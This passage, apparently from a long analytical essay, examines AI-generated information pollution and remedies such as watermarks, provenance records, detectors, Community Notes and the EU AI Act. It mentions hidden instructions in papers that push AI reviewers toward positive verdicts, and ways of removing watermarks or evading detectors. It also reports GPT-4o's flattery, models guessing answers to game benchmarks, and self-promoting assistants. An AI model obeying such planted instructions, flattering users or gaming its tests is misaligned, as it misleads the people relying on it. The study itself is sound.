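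State Department staff wrote, in notes for a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition that year, that the president had rejected Kyoto partly because of the coalition's input. This is unusually direct evidence that the lobby influenced the decision, but weaker evidence that doubt about the science did. The coalition also warned about energy prices and lost jobs, and those warnings could have persuaded a politician who accepted the science.

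Other countries offer a rough comparison with the United States. The European Union had the same research and the same doubters, and it started a carbon market in 2005. Canada ratified Kyoto, let its emissions rise far above its target, and withdrew in 2011. So a government could act despite the doubters, and it could also accept the science and still fail to act. Cutting emissions costs each country money now, while most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations, and that would have caused long delays even without manufactured doubt. Such doubt probably made the American delay longer, especially once scepticism became a sign of party loyalty, but any figure in years would be a guess.

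Generative AI could make such campaigns cheaper, though the cost of writing was never the main obstacle. The coalition needed access to politicians and a few people with scientific credentials whom journalists would quote. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists effects on the information ecosystem among seven mechanisms through which AI could amplify environmental harm, and traces these mechanisms to concentrated power, limited governance, commercial pressure and the opacity of AI systems. This fits the history of climate policy, where companies paid to spread doubt because they already had an interest in delay.

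### AI policy in 2025 and 2026

AI might pollute the debate about AI policy. In July 2026 a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier" addressed the speed of AI development. The American president rejected AI guardrails in September. A voluntary White House accord and a dialogue between the United States and China followed. Companies and governments were willing to make promises and to talk, but they did not set binding limits.

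Either confusion about the facts or rivalry could produce that result. A leader who thinks warnings about AI are exaggerated has no reason to accept strict rules, but may sign a voluntary agreement because it doesn't bind them. Two governments in the stag hunt described earlier might also open a dialogue and refuse to bind themselves, even if both were convinced of the danger, because neither was sure enough that the other would cooperate.

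If confusion were the main obstacle to binding limits, a convincing demonstration of the danger should have been enough to bring them about. Under rivalry, it would have achieved little without some assurance that competitors would stop too. Companies face the same problem. Parts of the AI industry also supported a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate blocked in 2025, and they had commercial reasons to do so whatever they believed about the risks. Rivalry and commercial interest therefore seem to explain the lack of binding limits better than confusion does, although a leader's real reasons are rarely visible from outside.

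The case that bad information has blocked collective action would be much stronger if somebody had forged a safety test, leaked a fake document about Chinese progress or sent legislators thousands of machine-written letters from invented voters. There seems to be no documented case in which AI-made material of this kind affected the letter, the president's decision, the accord or the dialogue. Attempts may still come to light, because investigators often expose influence campaigns months after they start, and the accord and the dialogue are only weeks old.

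Bad information can also intensify a rivalry when nobody has forged anything. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Satellite photographs soon corrected the mistake by showing that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than the United States. Removing false newspaper articles would have made little difference, because the mistake came from thin intelligence, worst-case assumptions and people who stood to gain from a larger arsenal. A similar mistake about a rival's AI programme could do great harm, and it could happen even if the internet were free of false information.

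### The AI safety field's own channels

AI safety researchers are one of the groups that have to notice a danger and agree that it is real. They do this partly on LessWrong, a forum where a lot of AI safety work first appears, and partly through preprint servers and machine-learning conferences. All of these now receive a lot of machine-written text, and some of the people who run them have measured how much.

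LessWrong's moderators wrote their first rules on AI writing because more and more posts looked as if a language model had written them. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* allowed people to use AI as a writing assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result, spent at least one minute on every 50 words, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, that the style condition was in practice a ban on AI writing. They had enforced it mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

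The updated rules require authors to put AI output in a marked block that shows which model produced it. This requirement covers human writing that a model has substantially revised, but not light editing, or facts and arguments that authors found with a model's help and put in their own words. Software rejects posts that score above a threshold on an AI detector. The moderators extended this check to established users and decided to lower the threshold.

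The moderators see a post as a kind of testimony, and their reasons have little to do with false claims. When a researcher writes that a result surprised her, readers learn what an informed person expected, and they can ask her why. If a model added the sentence, they learn nothing about her, and she may realise when questioned that she doesn't believe it. Another argument, from the discussion of the first policy, is that readers can get chatbot text themselves at any time, using a prompt that suits them, while human writing is comparatively scarce.

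The other concern is moderators' attention. Raemon, a moderator, argued in the same discussion that moderators need to be able to rely on a submission being true without spending much time on it, so truth alone isn't enough. The effort of writing used to provide some of that assurance, because few people would work for a week on an idea they hadn't thought about. A model can now produce in a minute an essay that looks like a week's work, so a moderator has to read the essay to judge it.

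Some good researchers objected to the new rules. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, often dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose in his own style, and then edits the result. He thought he would have to label several of his widely read posts as AI output, and expected readers to skip anything with that label. Moderators replied that his posts were fine and that the detector had scored them zero. They were less willing to let authors decide for themselves, because even respected users often misjudged whether AI editing had changed their meaning.

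Academic archives have gone further. In late 2025, arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them. SocArXiv, a similar archive for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, though it accepted some empirical work on AI in society case by case. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators and give them time to write a policy. A careful author with a paper on how AI models behave had to go elsewhere because of what other people submitted, which is the harm to bystanders that the word "pollution" implies.

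The most detailed figures come from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, required authors to write the text substantially themselves. The organisers ran all 969 submissions through Pangram's AI-text detector (NeurIPS, 2026). The detector flagged every passage in 28.2% of them, compared with 8.2% a year earlier. It flagged none of the 159 papers in a comparison set from 2022, before ChatGPT.

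The organisers worried that a 300-word passage might be flagged for a few machine-written sentences, so they repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words. They then rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review and asked for proof that the authors had written another 123 (12.7%) themselves. Twenty-two of the rejected papers had lower scores than most of the others, but their authors had denied using AI or failed to declare it.

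These numbers depend heavily on one company's AI detector. The organisers cite audits that put its false alarm rate below 0.1%, which would be about one paper in this track. Their own check of which kinds of AI assistance it flags used only ten short samples, and they accept that it is often impossible to tell careful users of AI from careless ones. They still put the burden of proof on authors because, they say, submitting a machine-written paper "externalises the cost of verifying that work, imposing it on reviewers".

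No venue seems to have published a figure for the hours involved. As a rough estimate with assumed numbers, if three reviewers had each spent three hours on every one of the 178 rejected papers, they would have spent about 1,600 hours, or most of a working year for one person. Screening saved that time, but somebody had to design the tests, study borderline cases and read the appeals. The time spent is a real burden on volunteers, but it is small for a field with thousands of researchers, and it doesn't show that any important safety result went unnoticed.

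AI is also only part of why reviewers are short of time. The AAAI conference, another large AI meeting, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, up from about 15,000 the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes overburdened reviewers, tighter deadlines and the need to recruit less experienced people. AI tools must account for some of that growth, because they make it easy to write a bad paper, but the field is also attracting more people and money, and young researchers need publications to get jobs.

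Peer review may be in more danger than the papers. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an industry estimate, not peer-reviewed, that AI entirely wrote about 21% of the official reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference. By contrast, NeurIPS reports that Pangram's detector found only 1% of that conference's accepted papers to be AI-generated. The comparison isn't quite fair, since accepted papers have passed a selection and reviews haven't. Still, it suggests that the selection of papers was working, while reviewers may have had AI write about a fifth of the reviews.

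That leaves conferences open to manipulation. Researchers have already begun to study papers with hidden instructions that tell an AI reviewer to give a positive verdict. Formal rules don't seem to solve the problem. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites a notice that ICML, another leading conference, had to publish in March 2026 about violations of its reviewing policy. AAAI instead officially added AI-written reviews in a conference-wide trial. A conference with 30,000 submissions and too few people to read them can't easily refuse machine-written reviews, though it loses little by refusing machine-written papers.

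## What can be done about it, and how well it works

Forums and conferences that receive too much machine-written text have mostly responded with rules and detectors. Proposals for the wider information ecosystem also include labels, notes, corrective chatbots and changes to the models. The fourth premise of the case for prioritising this problem is that more effort on such measures would remove a worthwhile share of the harm. Several work in trials, but many depend on platforms that have little to gain from cooperating.

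### Provenance records

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its records of a file's origin and edits are known as Content Credentials, and they work like this:

1. When a camera takes a photo or an AI model generates one, the software writes a short record of what made the file and when.
2. The software computes a hash, a string of characters that changes if anybody alters the image, and adds it to the record. It then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.
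3. If someone edits the photo in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed entry of its own.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signatures against a list of trusted signers.

Forging a record without a key is hard, but anyone can delete one. Converting the file, re-saving it or taking a screenshot can remove the record, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page about Anthropic's Claude models. Social platforms often remove records too, because they compress uploads and discard the attached data. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see it.

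A file that has lost its record looks just like a file that never had one. As an invented example, suppose 80% of AI images come from companies that attach records, 90% of those images still have them at upload, and platforms keep and display 30% of the records they receive. Viewers then see a record on 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 22%, of AI images. Getting every AI company to attach records would raise that only to 27%, while getting platforms to keep and display every record they receive would raise it to 72%. In practice, too, platforms seem to be where most records are lost. Starting in January 2027, a California law signed in 2025 requires large platforms to show these records to users and bars them from knowingly removing them.

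Even perfect cooperation wouldn't catch people who choose a tool that attaches no record. C2PA may therefore be more useful for proving that a recording is genuine than for catching fakes. A reporter whose footage carries a camera's signature has good evidence against a politician who calls it fake. The date in a record could also expose an old photo with a new caption, which is a more common trick than AI fakery in the data from X. But many genuine recordings still have no record, so people can't treat a missing one as suspicious. A camera can also be tricked into signing an image it didn't take. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing service after a user found a way to do this with one of its cameras.

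### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when attached data is lost. To watermark a picture, software makes tiny changes to its pixels that people can't see but a detector can find. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes Google DeepMind's SynthID, whose marks can survive cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots. People can still remove many image watermarks by adding noise to the picture and having an AI model reconstruct it.

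A text watermark works through the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several would do equally well. Normally the model uses a random number to choose between them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermarked model replaces that random number with one computed from a secret key and the few words that came before.

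The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a simple version in 2022. The model gives each candidate word *i* a probability pᵢ, the key produces a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for it, and the program picks the word with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ). Over many contexts, each word still comes up with its usual probability, so the text reads normally, but the chosen words tend to have high values of r. Someone with the key can recompute these values and average them. The average should be close to 0.5 for human text and higher for watermarked text. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, in which candidate words compete in a kind of knockout tournament, but detection relies on the same idea.

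The pattern is easier to detect in longer passages, as an invented example shows. Suppose a program has an even choice between two candidates for 40% of the words in a text and no choice for the rest. At each free choice, it picks the candidate with the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The numbers for those words average two thirds and the numbers for the forced words average one half, so the whole text averages about 0.567. About 1 in 400 human texts of 150 words would score that high by luck, but practically none of 1,000 words would. If an editor reworks the 1,000-word passage so that only a quarter of the pattern survives, its average falls to about 0.517, and roughly 1 in 30 human texts of that length would match it.

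In factual writing and code, there is often only one correct next word, as after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". The watermark can't influence word choice at those points.

Watermarking reduces the quality of writing only in very short texts, according to Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European code on marking AI content. She says this is why the code sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports her comments as a reply to critics who say that any interference with word choice must make writing worse. Anthropic notes that Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in their ratings. The mathematics supports the claim that watermarking need not reduce quality, though both companies have an interest in making it.

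Removal is the more serious problem. Infostart points out that the pattern practically disappears if someone has the text translated into English and back, or rewrites it with an open model on their own computer. Anybody can download an open model, and whoever runs it can also switch off its watermarking. A propagandist can therefore avoid the mark. Honest work can still carry it. If a novelist writes her own book and has Claude translate it, the translation is watermarked throughout because Claude chose every word of it.

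A mark does not prove that content is fake, whatever the medium. A genuine photograph can carry an AI company's credential because someone used AI to convert or retouch it, and a politician could then cite the credential as evidence that the scene never happened.

Ordinary readers can't check most text themselves. As of early December 2026, Anthropic offers a free checker for its file credentials, but only some business customers and approved organisations, such as regulators, news outlets and fact-checkers, can use its text detector. The detector also can't recognise other companies' watermarks, because they use different keys. Restricting access is reasonable, since anyone could use a public detector to keep editing a text until the detector no longer flagged it. But with access restricted, a text watermark helps the public only if a platform or newspaper checks on their behalf.

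### AI-text detectors

Detectors such as Pangram's look for patterns typical of machine writing, including words and sentence structures that models use often. They don't need a watermark key, and they work on text from models that never had a watermark. However, some people write in similar ways, so detectors can mistake their writing for a machine's.

A text flagged by an AI detector is more likely to be human-written when AI text is rare. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 5%, with a detector that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It flags 450 of the 500 AI essays and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so about 17% of the flagged essays (95 of 545) are human-written. If AI wrote only 1% of the essays, more than half of the flagged essays (99 of 189) would be human-written.

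In general, if b is the share of text written by AI, s the share of that text the detector catches and f its false alarm rate, the share of flagged writers who are innocent is f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + sb]. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, roughly what the audits cited by NeurIPS found for Pangram's detector, only about 2% of the accused in the first example would be innocent. The detector that OpenAI released in January 2023, and withdrew within six months, caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. At the same university, 87% of the people it flagged would have been innocent.

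Detectors can also be unfair to some groups even when their average error rate is low. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran English-test essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the essays as AI-written. Newer detectors are much better, but an organisation that punishes people based on a detector's score should know the detector's error rate for the groups those people belong to.

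Detectors are more useful for measuring how much AI text a large collection contains, or for deciding which submissions need a closer look. They don't check whether a text is true, and people who want to evade detection can test their drafts with the same software.

### Notes from the crowd

Community Notes on X are closer to the real problem, because the people who write them can deal with a false caption as easily as an AI fake. Anybody could flood a simple voting system with supporters, so X looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Its published algorithm models user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

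rating ≈ μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate, and the two f terms measure how well the note's slant matches the user's. iₙ is how helpful people find the note after allowing for the other terms. X generally shows a note once iₙ reaches about 0.4. A note that one political side loves and the other hates gets a large f and a small iₙ, so it stays hidden.

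In a 2025 PNAS study, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received notes with similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by 44%. But over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only about 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. Dividing 12 by 46 suggests that about a quarter of the reposts would have come after the note. If notes appeared early enough that half the reposts were still to come, the same 46% drop would cut total reposts by 23%.

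Notes could therefore do a lot more good if they appeared faster, but it takes time for enough raters to agree, and most proposed notes never reach the threshold. In 2025 X began letting outside developers use AI to draft notes, while people still decided which ones appeared. This could speed up the writing, but it gives raters more to read. An AI that learns from their ratings might also become better at sounding fair than at being accurate.

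### Conversations that correct false beliefs

Unlike a note, which gives everyone the same correction, a chatbot can answer a person's particular reasons for a false belief. The best-known test of this is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a 2024 *Science* paper by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to describe it and the evidence that convinced them. Participants then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory with some of them and discussed something unrelated with the others.

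Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, so a person who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would typically end at around 64. About a quarter of the believers no longer thought their theory was more likely true than false. The effect had not faded when the researchers contacted people again after ten days and two months. It also held for people who considered the theory important to their identity. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

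This is a large and durable effect for a conversation of under ten minutes. In experiments on political persuasion, most of the effect had worn off when researchers followed up. Perhaps the correction lasts because people learn a specific fact that refutes their main piece of evidence, whereas they keep hearing new arguments about a topic like housing policy.

It is hard to get believers to have the conversation. Participants were paid to take part, and somebody who thinks AI companies belong to the conspiracy won't volunteer. The technique would reach many more people if ordinary assistants used it whenever a user brought up a false claim, which depends on how companies train them.

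### Changing the models

Developers can make a model more accurate by rewarding it for accuracy. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues had a model write several answers to each question, split the answers into separate claims, and checked the claims against reference articles or by measuring how consistently the model gave the same answer. They then trained the model to prefer its more accurate answers. Its error rate was 58% lower than the standard chat version's for short biographies and 40% lower for medical questions. The model was small and old by today's standards, but the method needs few human checkers.

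Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that models make things up partly because most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If a test deducts three points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p) on average. That is positive only if p is above 75%, so a model that is less sure than that does better by saying "I don't know".

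Training against flattery (researchers call it sycophancy) is harder, because many users like being flattered. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun praising bad ideas and encouraging users' doubts and anger. OpenAI said it had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its testers had felt that something was off, but its measurements looked good. Its launch checks didn't include a specific test for flattery, and a reliable one might have stopped the release.

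In a 2024 Forethought essay on AI and public reasoning, Lukas Finnveden suggests that independent evaluators publish reports on how truthful popular AI systems are. Besides counting true and false statements, they could check whether a system contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences, or becomes evasive on topics where its developer has money at stake. They could also quiz people on a subject after they had discussed related topics with the AI. If people did systematically worse than before, the system might be misleading them. This test is especially useful because it measures the harm directly and would catch answers that are true but misleading.

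Finnveden also wants evaluators to compare how well a model persuades people of true claims with how well it persuades them of any claim, true or false. A model that is good at both would be useful for teaching but also dangerous as a tool for propaganda, so a high persuasion score alone isn't very informative.

AI developers differ on whether their risk frameworks should cover manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, makers of the most capable models must assess harmful manipulation along with three other risks, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. None of the three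 documents covers bulk slop. This may be reasonable, since no single model is responsible for it and testing one model would reveal little about the total.

Model-level work doesn't help with models that someone has deliberately retrained. A propagandist can download an open model and retrain it by rewarding falsehoods, just as researchers rewarded one for persuasion. But a change to a popular assistant affects every conversation people have with it, and users don't have to notice a label or install anything.

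### AI tools for better judgement

Forethought is more interested in building tools that help people reason than in removing what misleads them. Its paper *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that many useful tools for forecasting or tracking misinformation could already run on current models, but that nobody has put in enough work to build them. As AI takes over more software development, anyone with enough computing power may be able to build such tools quickly. It will then be harder to make sure the tools are accurate and that people trust the ones that deserve it.

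Forecasting is the easiest case because forecasts can be checked against what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event that happens scores 0.01, and someone who gives it 30% scores 0.49. A developer can train a tool to lower its average score over thousands of questions. To avoid waiting years for answers, Forethought suggests training models only on text from before a given date and testing them on later events.

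No such score exists for a question like whether an AI system deserves moral consideration, and training a tool on answers people find helpful might reward persuasiveness over truth. Forethought calls this danger "epistemic misalignment". Suppose a checking tool is right on 99% of the claims users can verify but is biased in one direction on the 5% of claims they can't. Users will have excellent evidence that the tool is reliable, but they will depend on it most for the claims it gets wrong. A government could then underestimate a risk because its best source of advice was wrong about it, which is the kind of unforced error Finnveden worries about.

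Trust in a bad tool could also be hard to undo, because people adopt tools that others trust, and a popular assistant may recommend itself or talk down its rivals. The same essay calls this the main risk with misinformation trackers, since whoever runs a widely trusted one has enormous influence over what people believe. It proposes open systems that outsiders can audit, and suggests that groups that can't afford to build tools could publish evaluations of them instead. Evaluation is cheaper, and it gives rich companies a reason to improve their tools.

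Delaying these tools doesn't obviously make lock-in less likely, since some tool will win early trust anyway. If careful people hold back, that tool may come from a careless company. But the case for the tools' benefits still rests mostly on argument, with nothing like the trials of notes or corrective conversations. Forecasting tools seem the safest place to start because their mistakes eventually become obvious.

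### What European law requires

The most ambitious law on marking AI content is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which imposes separate duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work. Article 50 was due to apply in full from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package to simplify the Act, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking the systems' output, a deadline that has now passed. The table shows the duties relevant to information pollution, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* describe them.

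| Who | Duty | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of generative systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 | Mark output so that machines can detect it | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of older generative systems | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| Deployers who publish deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
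| Deployers who publish AI text on matters of public interest | Disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

A company that breaks the marking rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

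A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with the law, which requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that, according to the code, no single technique currently meets all four requirements for content that may spread online. Most content therefore needs at least two layers of marking, usually a signed record and a watermark. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, thinks only C2PA fits its description of the signed record. Free-form text can't carry such a record. According to the law firm Freshfields, it therefore needs only one layer, and text under 200 tokens needs no watermark.

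About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission. Companies that don't sign have to prove that their own methods are good enough. The law also has some effect outside Europe, since Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. But six of the 19 models on Anthropic's list may not carry the watermark reliably if a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

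The disclosure rules have some large gaps. According to *2 december*, in the Swedish business paper Dagens PS, people who post AI content privately don't have to label it, so the rules miss a lot of what appears on social media. A content farm might also escape the rule on text by naming an editor who skims each article, although regulators could decide that this isn't real review. Article 50 applies to the makers and professional users of AI, so it doesn't oblige platforms to show viewers the marks they find. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk quotes, says providers will have to work with platforms on this.

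Enforcement may also be patchy. In Sweden, the telecoms regulator PTS has a mandate to check the marks only until 31 December 2026. It then becomes part of a new digital agency, and Dagens PS found no mention of supervision under the AI Act in that agency's instructions. The last of the marking duties took effect only days ago, so nobody can yet say whether Article 50 reduces deception.

Even good labels could make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when only some false headlines carried a warning, people believed the unmarked false ones slightly more. If most AI pictures have a label, viewers may similarly assume that a picture without one is real, which would help people who remove the labels.

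### Do these measures only treat symptoms?

The objection is that people make junk because it pays, share falsehoods because they suit their side, and believe them because they distrust official sources, and that a watermark changes none of these reasons. An opinion piece in the Observer, by an author who has worked with social platforms, argues that mass-produced posts raise the activity figures platforms depend on, so slop makes a platform appear to be growing. On this view, researchers choose labels and detectors because they know how to build them, and call the problem tractable even though these tools don't address its causes.

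Marking and detection are of limited use because they help people who already want to know where something came from, and most users scroll on without asking. Cutting off advertising money for mass-produced channels would address the cause more directly, and a platform could identify these channels by volume and repetition without proving that AI was involved. The platform would lose some income, though, so outside pressure probably matters more than better technology.

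The objection that these measures treat symptoms rather than causes is weaker against notes and corrective conversations. Notes reduce sharing even among people who had reasons to share, and Costello and colleagues changed the minds of people who cared deeply about their conspiracy theories. Treating symptoms is also worthwhile if it takes few resources and the symptoms themselves do the damage. The objection doesn't apply to flattery, because better training and testing would change its cause, which is how companies train their products.

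None of these measures can address causes such as party loyalty and the decline of local newspapers, so the fourth premise is only partly true. It is strongest for the behaviour of popular assistants and weakest for the public web.

### Who has to act

AI safety researchers can contribute most by working on the models themselves. They know how to test for behaviour that a model shows only in some contexts, how training rewards go wrong, and how to get honest answers from a system whose knowledge may exceed its examiner's. That last problem, known as scalable oversight, overlaps with work on tools for better judgement. Finnveden recommends experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth in areas where they can't check the answer. The results would also help engineers supervise an AI whose work they can't fully verify, so a researcher could justify the experiments as work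 on either problem. Safety researchers are also used to attacking their own defences, which is useful for testing whether a watermark survives attempts to remove it.

The remaining measures depend on people outside AI safety. Cryptographers and camera makers have already built most of what provenance requires, but platforms need to stop deleting provenance data. X can make Community Notes faster, and its rivals can copy the system, without any new theory of alignment. Regulators need staff to check whether companies mark their AI output, and Sweden still has to assign a regulator to do this after New Year. Propaganda sites reach chatbots through gaps in news coverage, which will remain until news organisations can afford reporters to fill them.

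## The objection that it distracts from existential risk

AI safety researchers could do useful work on how popular models behave, but it would take time away from their other work. Few people know how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities or sabotaging the code it writes. A small number of foundations, companies and governments pay for most of that work, and ministers will listen to only so many warnings about AI. A programme on information pollution would use some of the staff, money and political attention. If existential risk is far larger than the harm from pollution, these resources would do much more good if used to reduce existential risk, and even a successful programme on pollution could do less good than the work it displaced.

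People who work on present harms complain, in turn, that talk of existential risk distracts from those harms. In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about human extinction an "absurd use of our time" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’*). A Nature editorial from the same month, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argues that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, objects that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

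Some of these critics count information pollution among the problems that talk of extinction pushes aside. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, call machine-written text a "noxious and insidious pollutant of our information ecosystem". A House of Lords committee has warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the nearer-term security risks the committee identified include disinformation.

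Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that studies the social effects of automated systems, say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that they take long-term risks seriously and that work on present and future risks could in theory inform each other. They think this fails when people multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future generations, because no present harm can outweigh the result and present harms will always come second. They also suspect that such calculations undervalue long causal chains, such as one in which rights violations weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats. This is close to the risk-factor argument for tackling pollution. Müller and Spielkamp accept that their suspicion needs empirical research.

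Both complaints assume that work on one concern displaces work on the other. Suppose a year of existential-risk work does k times as much good as a year of pollution work, and a share d of pollution work comes at the expense of existential-risk work. If a year of pollution work does 1 unit of good, it also displaces work that would have done d × k units, so it is worth doing only if d is below 1/k. If k is 20, the limit is 5%. Someone who accepts that figure should oppose a project that takes a tenth of its staff from existential-risk work, but has no reason to oppose one that takes nobody from it. Hanna and Bender would put k near zero and worry about displacement in the other direction. If there is no displacement, both complaints fail, whatever k is. d could also be negative, if pollution work brought new people or allies to existential-risk work.

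### What existential warnings do to public opinion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of displacement so far. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI, a second read about present dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading differed in content but not in style.

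Participants then rated existential risks, benefits, and present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point in both experiments that used a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. The rise was smaller in the third experiment, and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

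The only hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where the headlines about existential risk lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in the third experiment rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though the existential harms included catastrophe for humanity. A ten-point scale probably can't show how much worse people think one outcome is than another.

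These results are good evidence against the claim that Gomez and Nature make, at least as a claim about what the public thinks. They provide much less evidence about the objection to pollution work, which is that it distracts from existential risk. The experiments had a group that read only about present harms, so the data could be used to test whether such stories reduce concern about extinction, but Hoes and Gilardi don't report that test. The two effects needn't be symmetrical, because a story about AI wiping out humanity makes AI seem dangerous in general, while a story about fake pictures might make it seem like a nuisance.

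The main analysis also uses separate ratings, so participants could give every risk a high score, but a finance minister with one budget can't give every risk high priority. Hoes describes the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

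### Policy, publicity and money

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the existential-risk camp, looked for real-world evidence that attention to one set of risks reduces attention to the other. In late 2023 he examined what had happened since the spring, when warnings about extinction became front-page news. He gathered five kinds of evidence and considered each weak on its own.

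- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, deception, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, content disclosure and electoral interference. But three of the four sessions on risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit dealt with subjects related to existential risk.
- **Searches.** Google users mostly searched for critics of present-day AI, and for their organisations, as much as before or more. In Grunewald's statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.
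- **Followers.** Prominent critics gained followers on Twitter faster during and after the wave of publicity than before it.
- **Funding.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.
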